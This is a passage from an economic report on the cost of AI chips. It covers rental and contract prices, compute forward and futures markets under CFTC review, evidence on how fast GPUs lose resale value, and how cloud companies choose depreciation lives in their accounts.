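| $16.00 (Oracle's list price) | 5 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| $10.50 (CoreWeave's list price) | 8 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| $5.00 | 18 months | 22 months | 27 months |
| $3.60 (estimated contract price) | 26 months | 31 months | 69 months |

The one-year result depends almost entirely on list prices. At the estimated contract price, the payback period is more than two years even if the rent never falls, and nearly six years if it falls by 30% a year. These periods exclude any return to lenders and shareholders. Recovering the full cost in eight months would imply a return of more than 100% a year, far above the 40.7% in SemiAnalysis' model for the strong market of mid-2026.

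The contract price of $3.60 is still above the break-even rent for a fully rented rack, which is $2.56 if the rack loses 30% of its value in a year. If investors expected it to lose about half, the break-even rent would be $3.60. The October 2025 prices are therefore consistent with either a healthy profit or an ordinary return on an asset that investors expected to become obsolete quickly.

This weakens Carpinelli and colleagues' broader argument that short chip lives are less worrying than critics claim because data centres recover their cost so quickly. The argument holds for a provider that can sell most of its hours at list price, but a provider that signs one-year contracts and has to renew them at falling rents has much more to lose from a short chip life.

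### Is the market rent the true cost even to an owner?

An AI company that uses its own chips gives up the rent that a customer would have paid. If the market pays $5.00 per GPU-hour and the company's full cost is $3.00, using the chips in-house costs the company $5.00, because it spends $3.00 and gives up a $2.00 profit. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* points out that if cloud companies keep chips for their own researchers only when the work is worth at least the rent, the rent also measures the value of the least valuable work they choose to do. The paper describes its $2.40 rate as probably a lower bound for companies that do only research training.

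The user cost and the market rent are both opportunity costs. The user cost compares using the chips with selling them, while the market rent compares using them with leasing them out. The owner's actual cost of using the chips is the value of the better alternative. Selling and leasing are worth about the same when the equilibrium condition holds, but leasing is usually better in a shortage.

The same reasoning lowers the cost in a glut. If an hour rents for only $1.50, using it in-house costs the company $1.50, even though the rack loses value faster than that. Most of that loss comes from newer chips and would happen even if the company didn't use the rack.

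Even if the argument is right, the rental rate needs adjusting. A leased chip would have idle hours, so at a rent of $5.00 with 85% of hours sold, the company gives up $4.25 per hour, less the cost of finding and supporting customers. It should also use the price it could get, which for a large cluster is a negotiated contract price rather than a list price.

A more serious objection to treating the market rent as the owner's cost is that a large owner would push the rent down by leasing out its chips. Suppose the rent is $3.00 per chip-hour and adding 100,000 chips to the market would lower it to $2.70. A company with no other chips to rent out would earn $2.70 per chip-hour. A cloud company that already rents out 300,000 chips would also eventually earn 30 cents less on each of those. The new chips would bring in $270,000 an hour but reduce its other rental income by $90,000, so its revenue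 would rise by $1.80 per new chip-hour. The cost of using a whole cluster in-house can therefore be well below the market rent.

An owner can sometimes lease a large block of computing capacity to a single customer that needs it, without offering it to the whole market. MBI Deep Dives reports that when xAI couldn't use all its capacity, it sold some to Anthropic and Google. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* also lists xAI among the companies that have disclosed large wholesale transfers, some worth billions of dollars. Developers short of computing may be able to take even a very large block without much effect on the general price.

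Another objection is that leasing chips to a competitor helps it build a better model. If each hour leased costs the owner $1.00 in future profit, a $3.00 hourly rent is worth only $2.00. The xAI sales show that a developer will sometimes supply its direct rivals anyway. Large cloud companies do so routinely, although they often own a share of the customer. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic and is its main cloud provider. These companies gain from their customers' success as well as from the rent, so the deals don't show what an owner would charge a rival it had no stake in.

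The xAI case is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it involved capacity xAI wasn't using. Leasing out idle chips costs almost nothing. It is much less clear whether a company would lease out chips it needed for its next model, or at what price.

Some contracts prevent a company from leasing out the chips it rents. An AI company that has rented chips for three years and isn't allowed to sublet them gives up no rent by using them, and would save nothing by leaving them idle. But this is only true until the contract ends. When the company signed, it could have chosen a smaller contract, so the contract price was the cost of that decision. Some reservations are transferable, which gives their holders a market price to compare with in-house use.

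For a company's entire fleet, the market rent is usually an upper estimate of the owner's cost. The rent is also a poor guide to what the computing is worth to the company, which may be far more. MBI Deep Dives gives the example of Meta, which uses its chips to sell advertising and improve its own models.

### Why spot and forward prices are only loosely linked

A forward price is a price agreed today for something to be delivered later. For goods that people can store, it can't rise far above today's price. If a tonne of copper costs $10,000, and holding it for a year costs $1,000 in interest and $100 in storage, traders could profit from any one-year forward price above $11,100. They would buy copper, store it and sell it forward until the profit disappeared.

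Computing can't be stored, because a chip-hour that goes unused today is lost. The usual pricing rule for commodity futures therefore doesn't carry over to computing, according to recent research reported by 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) makes the same point about the answers that AI models generate, whose price has to adjust because there is no stockpile to absorb changes in demand. Electricity is the closest precedent. A forward price for computing depends mainly on the expected rent, with an allowance for risk.

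The nearest thing to storing computing is owning a chip, so forward rents are tied to the chip's price rather than to today's rent.

Contracts of different lengths also imply forward prices. Suppose a chip costs $2.40 an hour on a one-year contract and $2.10 on a two-year contract. Ignoring interest, the implied price for the second year is 2 × $2.10 − $2.40, or $1.80 an hour. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* stresses that such a rate comes from market prices and is not simply somebody's forecast. A trader could secure it by signing the two-year contract and subletting the first year. If the contract forbids subletting, traders can't do this, and the market price for the second year may differ from $1.80.

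Silicon Data has published forward rates of this kind for Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 since April 2026. At launch, the rates for long contracts were not always lower than on-demand rates, because some companies were paying extra to be sure of getting chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026).

A market is in backwardation when forward prices are below today's price. MBI Deep Dives reports that John Arnold, a former energy trader on Meta's board, described computing this way. Forward prices may be lower because people expect current chips to become obsolete as newer ones do the same work for less, or because they expect a current shortage to end.

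*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* expresses the forward price as

forward price = today's rent × e^((r + u − q − η)T)

where T is the time to delivery in years, r is the interest rate, u is the yearly cost of reselling a contract, q is the yearly benefit of having capacity reserved, and η is the rate of obsolescence. The paper assumes that r, u and q roughly cancel out, and sets η at 0.25 for about two and a half years after a chip's successor arrives and 0.20 for the next two. A chip that rents for $2.40 today would then have a forward price of $1.87 in one year and $1.46 in two, a fall of about 22% a year.

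Reserved capacity is very valuable in a shortage, so q is large and the curve falls faster than obsolescence alone would explain. TMTPost's figures for the B200 suggest this happened in 2026. If 12-month and 24-month contracts cost the same per hour in May, their rises of 22% and 14% by November imply that the price of the second year rose by only about 6%. Customers were paying much more for immediate access but expected most of the increase to disappear within a year.

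An owner estimating next year's user cost doesn't need to separate obsolescence from the end of a shortage, because both reduce the chip's resale price. The distinction matters for longer forecasts, since a shortage ends once but obsolescence continues. Buying now can still make sense when the curve is falling. MBI Deep Dives points out that waiting saves money only if the results of the computing can wait too, and that a company that delays also joins the queue for power and chips later.

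### Futures contracts and the US regulator

A futures contract is a standardised forward contract traded on an exchange. In the first half of 2026, the exchange operators CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) announced plans for GPU futures (Semafor, *The future of AI is an AI futures market*). Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026) estimates that the AI computing equipment installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, so the potential market is large.

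CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out the terms for H100 and B200 futures, which would settle in cash against Silicon Data's indexes, with contracts for each of the next 36 months. A cloud company that expects to have 1,000 H100s to rent next June could sell 1,000 June contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index is $2.00 in June, the company would receive $0.50 × 730 hours × 1,000, or $365,000, which would make up for the lower rent. The protection would be imperfect because the company's own rents may not follow the index.

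The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has to decide whether anyone could manipulate these contracts. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (August 2026) raises the problems of private deals, which account for most of the money in this market, and of indexes that use prices posted by providers. A large provider could bet on an index and then move it by changing its own posted prices.

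CME missed its planned launch on 5 October because the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, citing the contracts' novelty and complexity (정, 2026, *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*). CME's chief executive had already questioned the long review because the exchange Kalshi was offering a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The separate request for comment closed on 20 October and drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). There were no reports by early December that the CFTC had approved CME's contracts.

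| Exchange | Planned contract | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes | extended review ended 9 November, no approval reported |
| ICE | Ornn's GPU indexes | announced, no launch date |
| ICE | NATIVX COIL index of computing and connectivity, adjusted for energy use | expected in late 2026, subject to review |
| Nodal | Compute Desk's GPU rental index | seeking approval in November |
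| Architect | GPU rental prices | seeking approval in November |

Li and colleagues date the Nodal plan to September, and Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* describes ICE's energy-adjusted index. Srinivasan (2026) reports the November status of Nodal and Architect in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*. CME and ICE had only announced their futures in June, although *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* describes them as already launched then.

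## How fast do AI chips lose market value?

The user cost of a chip depends more on how fast the chip loses value than on any other input, and estimates of that rate conflict. Used-chip prices in early 2026 imply annual changes that range from a loss of half the remaining value to a small gain. Rents on older chips, the improvement of new chips and breakdown records each lead to yet another estimate.

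### What used chips sell for

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected eBay prices for two older Nvidia chips as of March 2026. The V100, which they say launched in May 2018 at $10,000, had fallen 99.4% to $60. The A100, launched in May 2020 at $12,000, had fallen 84.2% to $1,900.

The chips differ in age, so their total losses in value are hard to compare. A V100 that lost 48% of its remaining value every year would go from $10,000 to $60 in 7 years and 10 months. The equivalent rate for the A100 is 27% a year.

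The A100's rate of loss depends heavily on which resale price is right. A table in the same paper lists a used A100 at $5,800, which implies a loss of only 12% a year. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) gives a going price of $10,000 to $15,000, and even the low end implies a loss of 3% a year. Some of the gap may come from memory size, since Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 or 80 gigabytes, and some from the difference between buying loose chips in bulk and buying one tested unit.

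The H100 estimates disagree too. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for a new H100 in 2023. Cao and colleagues' used price of $18,500 in March 2026 implies a loss of about 16% a year. Barkr's used price of $25,000 to $30,000 implies a loss of 0% to 6% a year.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a curve to the eBay prices:

price = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here t is the time since release in months, τ sets how long the decline takes, and β sets its shape. If β is 1, the chip loses the same percentage of its value every year. The estimated β is 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100. Both are above 1, so the percentage lost each year grows as the chip ages. On the estimated curve, an A100 loses almost nothing in its first year and 69% of its remaining value in its sixth.

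The early part of that curve is guesswork, because bulk prices for used chips don't exist while large data centres are still running them. The data start three or four years after release, and only the launch price anchors the curve before then. But the researchers themselves paid $215 for a V100 in May 2024, when the curve gives about $700. Their price implies that the V100 lost 47% of its value a year from launch to that date, and 50% a year from then until March 2026. It therefore seems to have lost about half its value every year.

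These prices also cover only chips that big owners were already discarding, because a chip that still earns good rent rarely appears on eBay. According to Barkr, a used chip's price depends most on whether it sits in a working data centre with secure power or in a warehouse. The price of a loose chip therefore understates what an owner would lose by giving up an installed one.

The chip may also lose value faster than the equipment around it. The researchers' whole cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, a fall of 31%, while the price of its chips fell by about 70%. The other second-hand parts must therefore have more than doubled in price, from roughly $6,000 to $14,000. Part of that increase is probably due to memory prices, which SemiAnalysis estimates rose sixfold in a year.

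### A resale index at a record high

Barkr also publishes a monthly index of used GPU prices, which rose from 100 in July 2024 to a record 118.2 in March 2026, or about 11% a year. The index uses a hedonic regression, the statistical method described earlier for cloud prices, with a separate term for each GPU model. It compares H100s with H100s, so a shift in sales towards more expensive models doesn't raise the index.

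Barkr sells valuations of loan collateral to lenders, with a warranty backed by the insurer Munich Re. It gains if lenders are comfortable accepting GPUs as security, and its report argues that GPU values are more stable than critics think. Its access to data on private sales is an advantage, but outsiders can't check that data.

The index starts in July 2024, so it misses most of the fall in H100 prices, which had exceeded $40,000 second-hand in late 2023. Barkr describes adjusting for the model of chip but not for its age or condition. Hashrate Index, a trade publication, reports that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than those sold as is, so a larger share of refurbished chips would raise the average.

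Barkr contrasts the rising index with hourly H100 rents, which had fallen 60% to 70% from their peak, and concludes that the two markets have separated. But the fall in hourly rents is measured from an earlier date than the rise in the index. Over nearly the same period as the index, contract rents didn't fall. SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price was $2.35 an hour in both spring 2024 and March 2026.

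The report's description of a typical chip is more useful than the index. According to the report, GPUs lose 30% to 40% of their list price in the first year and then hold their value for two to four years. If so, a constant yearly depreciation rate is wrong for almost every year. With a first-year loss of 35%, the $40,000 example chip would have a user cost of $2.42 per used hour in year one. In year two it would lose no value, so its user cost would be just the required return, $0.35 per used hour.

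Some of that first-year loss may only reflect the gap between list prices and what buyers paid. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that Nvidia usually doesn't announce an official retail price for its best data-centre chips, and that large customers negotiate. If a company paid 20% less than list price, that discount accounts for a good part of its apparent loss.

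### What older chips earn

Rental rates cover chips still in use, which resale prices miss. In Ornn's index for 7 September 2026, an H100 rented for half as much per hour as a B200, the chip that replaced it. Nvidia's benchmark results, which Barkr cites, show the B200 training a model of GPT-3's size about twice as fast, so the rents were roughly in proportion to the work each chip could do.

In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar cites Silicon Data's rental rates for 17 December 2025, which were $1.35 an hour for an A100 and $2.10 for an H100. The A100 rented for 64% as much as the H100, though it has less than a third of the peak speed. Kshirsagar sees this as a sign that rents on both chips had collapsed to little more than their running costs.

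*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) estimates that running an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour, of which $0.05 is electricity and most of the rest is data-centre space. An owner who rents the chip out at $1.35 an hour would therefore keep about $0.95. That might not repay someone who had just bought the chip at its launch price, but the chip still earns far more than it costs to run.

Zeoli also tracks the A100's rental price from 2020, when Amazon charged $4.10 an hour. Six years later the chip rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, a decline of 15% to 21% a year. The decline for a single seller was probably slower, because these figures compare Amazon's list price with rates from cheaper sellers.

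A chip's value falls faster than its rent because running costs don't fall with the rent. If a chip rents for $2.00 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run, a 20% drop in rent to $1.60 cuts the owner's income after running costs by 25%, from $1.60 to $1.20. As the rent approaches the running cost, even a small further drop can eliminate the chip's remaining value. This may have happened to the V100. Cao and colleagues found that a cluster of V100s made economic sense only where electricity was cheap.

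### The rise in old chips' rents in 2026

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, reports that the A100's hourly rent rose 20% between March and September, six years after the chip came out. Over the same months, providers listed 13% more A100s and the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, so customers were renting about 37% more of them.

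The simplest explanation is the shortage of new chips. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough of Nvidia's newest hardware turned to the H100. Ornn's paper suggests another cause, the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on whatever hardware is cheapest. On one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a fully used A100 produced a million output tokens (word fragments) for $0.12, compared with $0.27 for an H100 and $0.15 for a B200. On Llama 2, an older model that needs more calculation per token, a million output tokens cost $0.16 on the B200 and an estimated $0.28 on the A100.

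Different testers measured the costs using different software. The paper also acknowledges it doesn't show that open-weight models caused the rise in rents. Ornn sells GPU price data and runs a market in computing, so it benefits from interest in older chips. Still, the numbers show why no single measure of speed determines an old chip's value.

AI chips can stay in use for years and still lose most of their market value. CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. A few months earlier, Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reported an analyst's view that old chips find useful work and don't depreciate very fast. But a chip that rents for $4.10 when new and $1.00 nine years later has lost most of its value, even if it has had customers throughout.

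Ornn publishes estimated prices for contracts of up to five years and uses them to calculate a rent for the last two years alone. The table compares that rent with the price of a one-month contract and converts the difference into a yearly fall over four years. The B300 is a faster version of the B200.

| Chip | Rent in years four and five, as a share of the one-month rent | Implied yearly fall |
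|---|---|---|
| A100 | 74% | 7% |
| H100 | 47% | 17% |
| H200 | 33% | 24% |
| B200 | 31% | 25% |
| B300 | 43% | 19% |

Ornn's analysts produced these prices, and nobody has promised to trade at them. They also reflect an expectation that the shortage will end, which lowers the later rents. Subtracting $0.40 an hour for running costs from September's rents makes the yearly fall 21% for the H100 and 28% for the B200. The A100's remaining fall is much smaller because most of its decline is over.

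### How fast new chips undercut old ones

Analysts who lack prices for used chips often estimate depreciation from price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of new hardware buys. If a dollar buys 41% more speed each year, the price of a given amount of speed falls by 29% a year, since 1/1.41 is 0.71. An older chip that competed only on speed would have to lose value at least that fast.

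Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted a constant growth rate to each measure. They left about a third of the chips out of the per-dollar calculations because they couldn't find reliable prices for them.

| What a dollar buys | Yearly growth | Equivalent yearly price fall |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 41% | 29% |
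| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 31% | 24% |
| Memory capacity | 9% | 8% |
| Memory speed | 8% | 7% |

Memory has improved much more slowly than speed, so how much value a chip loses depends on what its users need. Old chips used to run large models, where memory is often the limit, have faced much less competition from new chips than those used to train them. Barkr finds that memory capacity predicts a used chip's price better than peak speed does, and reports that an H200 may sell for twice as much as an H100. In September 2026, an H200 rented for only 39% more than an H100.

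Epoch AI measures the same trend but weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Using data on 24 chips from several companies between 2023 and 2025, it estimates growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That is equivalent to a price fall of 33% a year, or 26% to 40% across the interval. The average includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which Epoch AI prices at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, less than an outside buyer would pay.

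Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. An H100 owner who used the 49% average would have overestimated depreciation in 2023 and underestimated it in 2025.

Peak speed is also only a rough guide to what customers will pay. By Epoch AI's measure, the newest Blackwell chip in its data gave 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in late 2025. To match that, an H100's price would have had to fall from $26,000 to about $11,000, but a few months later used H100s were selling for at least $18,500. Peak speed can understate a newer chip's advantage, too. SemiAnalysis finds that Blackwell chips running leading models produce up to 30 times as many tokens per second as the H100's generation did a year earlier, far more than the difference in peak speed. That gain includes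 a year of software improvements, some of which would also help the older chips.

A chip's total loss of value should be somewhat larger than the change in price-performance implies, because price-performance leaves out ageing. If ageing reduced a chip's value by 5% a year and the price of equivalent new chips fell by 29% a year, the chip would keep 0.95 × 0.71 of its value after a year, a loss of about 33%.

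### How often chips break

Breakdowns have a small effect on how fast chips lose value. The longest public record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) describes almost seven years of data, from 2012 until the laboratory shut Titan down in 2019. In the two main kinds of failure, the computer lost contact with the GPU or the GPU's memory made an error that it couldn't correct.

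*SSH-Net* (2026) uses a cleaned version of these records to predict when each GPU first fails. About 22% of the 19,319 GPUs failed, 1,127 of them first by losing contact and 3,093 first by a memory error. That is 3% to 4% a year over the machine's life, or slightly more because replacement GPUs served for less than the full period. GPUs at the top of each cabinet failed more often than those at the bottom. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026), an economic study of when Titan's operators replaced GPUs, describes a temperature difference between cabinet levels.

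Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) assumes that the world's AI computing equipment depreciates at a much higher rate, 0.3 a year, on the grounds that Titan's GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. At a constant failure rate of 0.3 a year, only about one in eight of those GPUs would have lasted seven years without a failure, but 78% did. The 2.8 years is probably the average for only the GPUs that failed, leaving out those that were still working.

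The error matters because that model tracks how much computing capacity exists, and a working chip supplies the same capacity whatever its resale price. A rate near 30% is a plausible estimate of lost market value, but Titan's failures don't support it.

Newer chips seem more reliable. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 Nvidia GPUs in Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois, from January 2022 to May 2024. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, or all but seven minutes a day. Many errors stopped the user's job, but operators could usually clear them by resetting the GPU or restarting the server. One restart took 23 hours. Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job would need 5% to 20% spare GPUs to cover such interruptions. This adds to the cost of running chips but is not a loss in their value.

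Zeoli reports that six GPUs were replaced in the same cluster, at annual rates of 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s. Those rates correspond to about four A100s and two H100s, too few to show that either chip is less reliable. The H100s were new and typically ran at 20% of capacity in Cui and colleagues' data, so they may wear out faster in a busy training cluster.

A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year for the H100 comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. Over 54 days, 16,384 H100s had 220 stoppages from faulty GPUs or their memory, or about nine stoppages a year for every hundred chips. As Zeoli explains, Meta was counting interruptions. Most memory errors need only a restart, so Meta would have had to replace far fewer chips.

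Cloud companies generally retire GPUs that still work. Microsoft's cloud, for example, announced the end of its V100 service about seven and a half years after the chip's launch, according to Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation*. The article attributes most of the loss in value to new technology and recommends financial products that protect owners against the loss, which Ornn has an interest in promoting. Failure records support the article's explanation for the loss, since even Titan's failure rate of 4% a year is small compared with a 20% or 30% annual fall in value.

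### Separating age, date and generation

A chip's price depends on its age, on its generation and on the state of the market on the day of the sale. Nobody can estimate all three effects from prices alone, because any two of them determine the third. An H100 from 2022 is always four years old in 2026. In symbols, suppose

log price = a × age + b × date + g × release date

The date is the release date plus the age, so adding the same number to a and g and subtracting it from b leaves every predicted price unchanged. If a chip's price falls by 30% over a year, ageing may have lowered it by 30% in a steady market or by 10% in a market that fell by 22%, and both explanations fit the data equally well.

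The economists who studied personal computers could use processor speed in place of the release date because they had prices for many models each year. Nvidia has released only a few leading chips since 2020, so an analyst can mistake one chip's peculiarities for the effect of age. Buyers also value speed and memory differently depending on their work, which makes it hard to say how much better one generation is than the last.

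Comparing the rents of old and new chips on the same day removes the effect of overall market conditions. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* takes this approach for AI models. In Silicon Data's figures for mid-2026, the H100 rented for about 49% as much as its successor, the B200. In Ornn's figures for early September, the share was also 49%, although both rents were about a quarter higher. The two companies measure different rentals, but the comparison suggests that a general shortage raised the H100's rent and that its rent relative to the B200 had not changed.

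### How a shortage makes an older chip worth more

A chip's price is the discounted sum of its future rents. Suppose a chip will earn $10,000 after running costs this year, $7,000 next year, $4,900 and $3,430 in the two years after that, and then nothing. At a 10% required return, it is worth $20,900 now. A year later, with three payments left, it should be worth $12,990, a loss of 38%. A chip can still gain value over a year of use if its future rents rise enough.

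If a shortage doubles the next two years' earnings, the year-old chip is instead worth $23,400, a gain of 12%. After another year, only one year of doubled earnings is left before the final $3,430, and the price falls by half, to $11,740. An analyst who looked at only one of these years would conclude either that chips gain value or that they lose 50% a year.

New chips usually limit how far used prices can rise, because buyers have little reason to pay more for an old chip than for a better new one. The limit is weaker when buyers have to wait for new chips. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia hardly raised its prices during the boom, so customers who could get new chips bought them fairly cheaply, while those who couldn't had to bid for used chips or rent them.

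### Could retired chips flood the market?

Nvidia responds to doubts about chip lifetimes by arguing that older chips move on to less demanding work. A chip might train leading models for two years, then run finished models for customers and finally do low-priority jobs overnight. According to Princeton CITP's article, this logic is sound, but there probably won't be enough buyers at each stage. Nvidia sells far more chips than the universities and small companies that buy used ones could afford. Most businesses rent computing instead of owning it, and the companies with the power and cooling to run a used H100 are often the ones trying to sell theirs.

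Recent chip purchases are large enough to support the worry. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $28 billion on H100s and H200s in 2023 and $78 billion in 2024, then about $130 billion on the two main Blackwell chips in 2025. If large owners keep their chips for six years, the 2024 purchases would reach the used market in 2030, and a much larger quantity of Blackwell chips would follow a year later. The V100s that ended up at $60 were sold when the industry was far smaller.

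However, selling a retired chip doesn't add to the total supply, because the chip was already doing work for its first owner. New chips push down the rent on old ones even if nobody retires the old chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the Blackwell chips sold in 2025 had almost four times the total computing performance of the H100s and H200s sold in 2024. H100 rents still rose the following year because demand had grown even faster than supply.

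Princeton CITP argues that a data centre with a fixed power supply earns most by using that power for the chips that do the most work per watt. The speed per watt of each year's fastest Nvidia chip, at 16-bit precision, has grown by 55% a year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. An owner who can get new chips and the money to buy them will therefore eventually remove old chips to free up power, even if the old chips still cover their running costs. The old chips then need a buyer with spare power, and there may be few such buyers when power is scarce.

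The article, from December 2025, cited low rents at the time as evidence that the stages weren't working. Rents have since risen, so that evidence is out of date. The rise doesn't refute the rest of the argument, because old chips are easiest to sell during a shortage. A proper test would require new chips to be plentiful while owners are retiring H100s from 2024.

### A defensible range

The estimates look less contradictory alongside the conditions in which each one was made.

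| Evidence | Yearly loss | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| V100 resale price, 2018 to 2026 | 48% | follows the chip until it is almost worthless |
| A100 resale price, 2020 to 2026 | 3% to 27% | sources disagree about the price |
| H100 resale price, 2023 to 2026 | 0% to 16% | ends in a shortage |
| Barkr's index, July 2024 to March 2026 | a gain of 11% | starts after a large fall and ends in a shortage |
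| A100 hourly rent, 2020 to 2026 | 15% to 21% | ignores running costs and changes seller |
| Ornn's contract prices, H100 and newer | 17% to 25% | estimates that ignore running costs |
| Speed per dollar of new chips | 24% to 33% | ignores memory and ageing |
| Breakdowns | under 1% to about 4% | ignores obsolescence |

A reasonable estimate is that a leading AI chip loses 20% to 35% of its market value each year for its first four or five years. Estimates below 20% come mainly from prices during a shortage, or from rents before running costs are deducted. The upper end is close to the annual fall in the price of computing speed plus a few percentage points for ageing. Rates near 50% fit a chip's last years, when it has little value left. They would apply to a newer chip only if there were a glut or if new chips improved much faster than they have on average.

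The $40,000 example chip costs $1.61 per used hour in its first year if it loses 20% of its value a year, and $2.42 if it loses 35%. The example's 30% is slightly above the middle of that range, which makes it a cautious assumption.

The range describes an average over several years, and a single year can fall well outside it. Someone calculating the cost of a run in early 2026 should use prices from that period, which may show almost no depreciation. A forecast for 2027 has to allow for anything from another year of stable prices to prices falling by about half if the shortage ends.

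## Do company accounts understate the cost of AI chips?

The estimated yearly loss of 20% to 35% is based on market prices, but companies don't use market prices to calculate depreciation in their accounts. They use straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost equally over a chip's assumed useful life, so their reported profit depends on how long they assume the chip will last. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) points out that extending the assumed life of a $40,000 chip from four to eight years halves the yearly charge and raises reported profit, even though the chip is the same.

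### Who decides how long a chip lasts?

Managers choose the useful life, and auditors check that it is reasonable. Managers can revise it when their expectations change, but a revision does not alter past years' accounts. The company spreads the remaining cost over the years left in the new life. After two years of a six-year life, the $40,000 chip has a book value of $26,667. If the company then cuts the life to five years, it charges $8,889 in each of the last three years, instead of $6,667 in each of the last four.

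Large cloud companies depreciated their servers over three or four years until about 2020. Amazon was the first to lengthen this period, and by 2023 or 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all reached six years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). The later changes in the table come from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, which compile company filings, and from the 2026 annual reports of Microsoft and Oracle.

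| Company | Useful life of servers | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for part of the fleet | 3 to 4 years in 2020, 5 in 2022, 6 in 2024, back to 5 for part of the fleet in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | from 3 or 4 years to as many as 6 by 2023 or 2024 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 6 years | from 3 or 4 years to 6 by 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | 4 to 5 years in 2023, 5 in 2024, 5.5 from 2025 |
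| Oracle | 1 to 40 years for all property and equipment | |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | |

The range of useful lives in Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026) includes buildings, so readers can learn little from it about servers. Among CoreWeave's smaller rivals, Lambda assumed a useful life of five years and Nebius four in late 2025.

Amazon attributed its 2022 extension to better hardware, software and data-centre designs. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, it attributed its 2025 cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The cut applied to an unspecified "subset" of servers and networking equipment. It added $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation and reduced net income by $1.0 billion. The 2024 extension had reduced depreciation by $3.2 billion in its first year, so the cut reversed less than half of that reduction. But its quarterly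 effect grew from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to about $500 million in the last, presumably because Amazon kept installing more of the affected machines.

Meta lengthened its estimate of its equipment's useful life on the same day that Amazon shortened the estimate for some of its own. Meta (2025) attributed the change to an assessment of the equipment and expected it to reduce depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The actual reduction was $2.92 billion, which raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share.

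Both companies could be right, because a useful life is the time a particular owner expects to use a machine. Amazon rents its servers to customers who can switch to newer ones, while Meta runs its own advertising systems and doesn't rent computing to others. But only Meta can see what its old chips earn, which makes its estimate hard for outsiders to check.

Hudson Labs lists no further change at Amazon up to the first quarter of 2026. The main new revision that year concerned buildings. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026), Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, starting in July. Accounting rules treat a lease that covers most of a building's life much like a purchase, so the longer life means some future data-centre leases will count as ordinary rent instead. Microsoft includes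 leases treated like purchases in its capital spending but excludes ordinary rent. It adjusted its expected capital spending for 2026 to about $175 billion solely because of this change.

### Three years or six

The next table applies straight-line depreciation to the $40,000 chip from the user cost example. As before, the chip is used for 85% of the year, but it now has no resale value at the end.

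| Useful life | Yearly charge | Per used hour | Per used hour, with a 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13,333 | $1.79 | $2.16 |
| 4 years | $10,000 | $1.34 | $1.69 |
| 5 years | $8,000 | $1.07 | $1.42 |
| 6 years | $6,667 | $0.90 | $1.23 |

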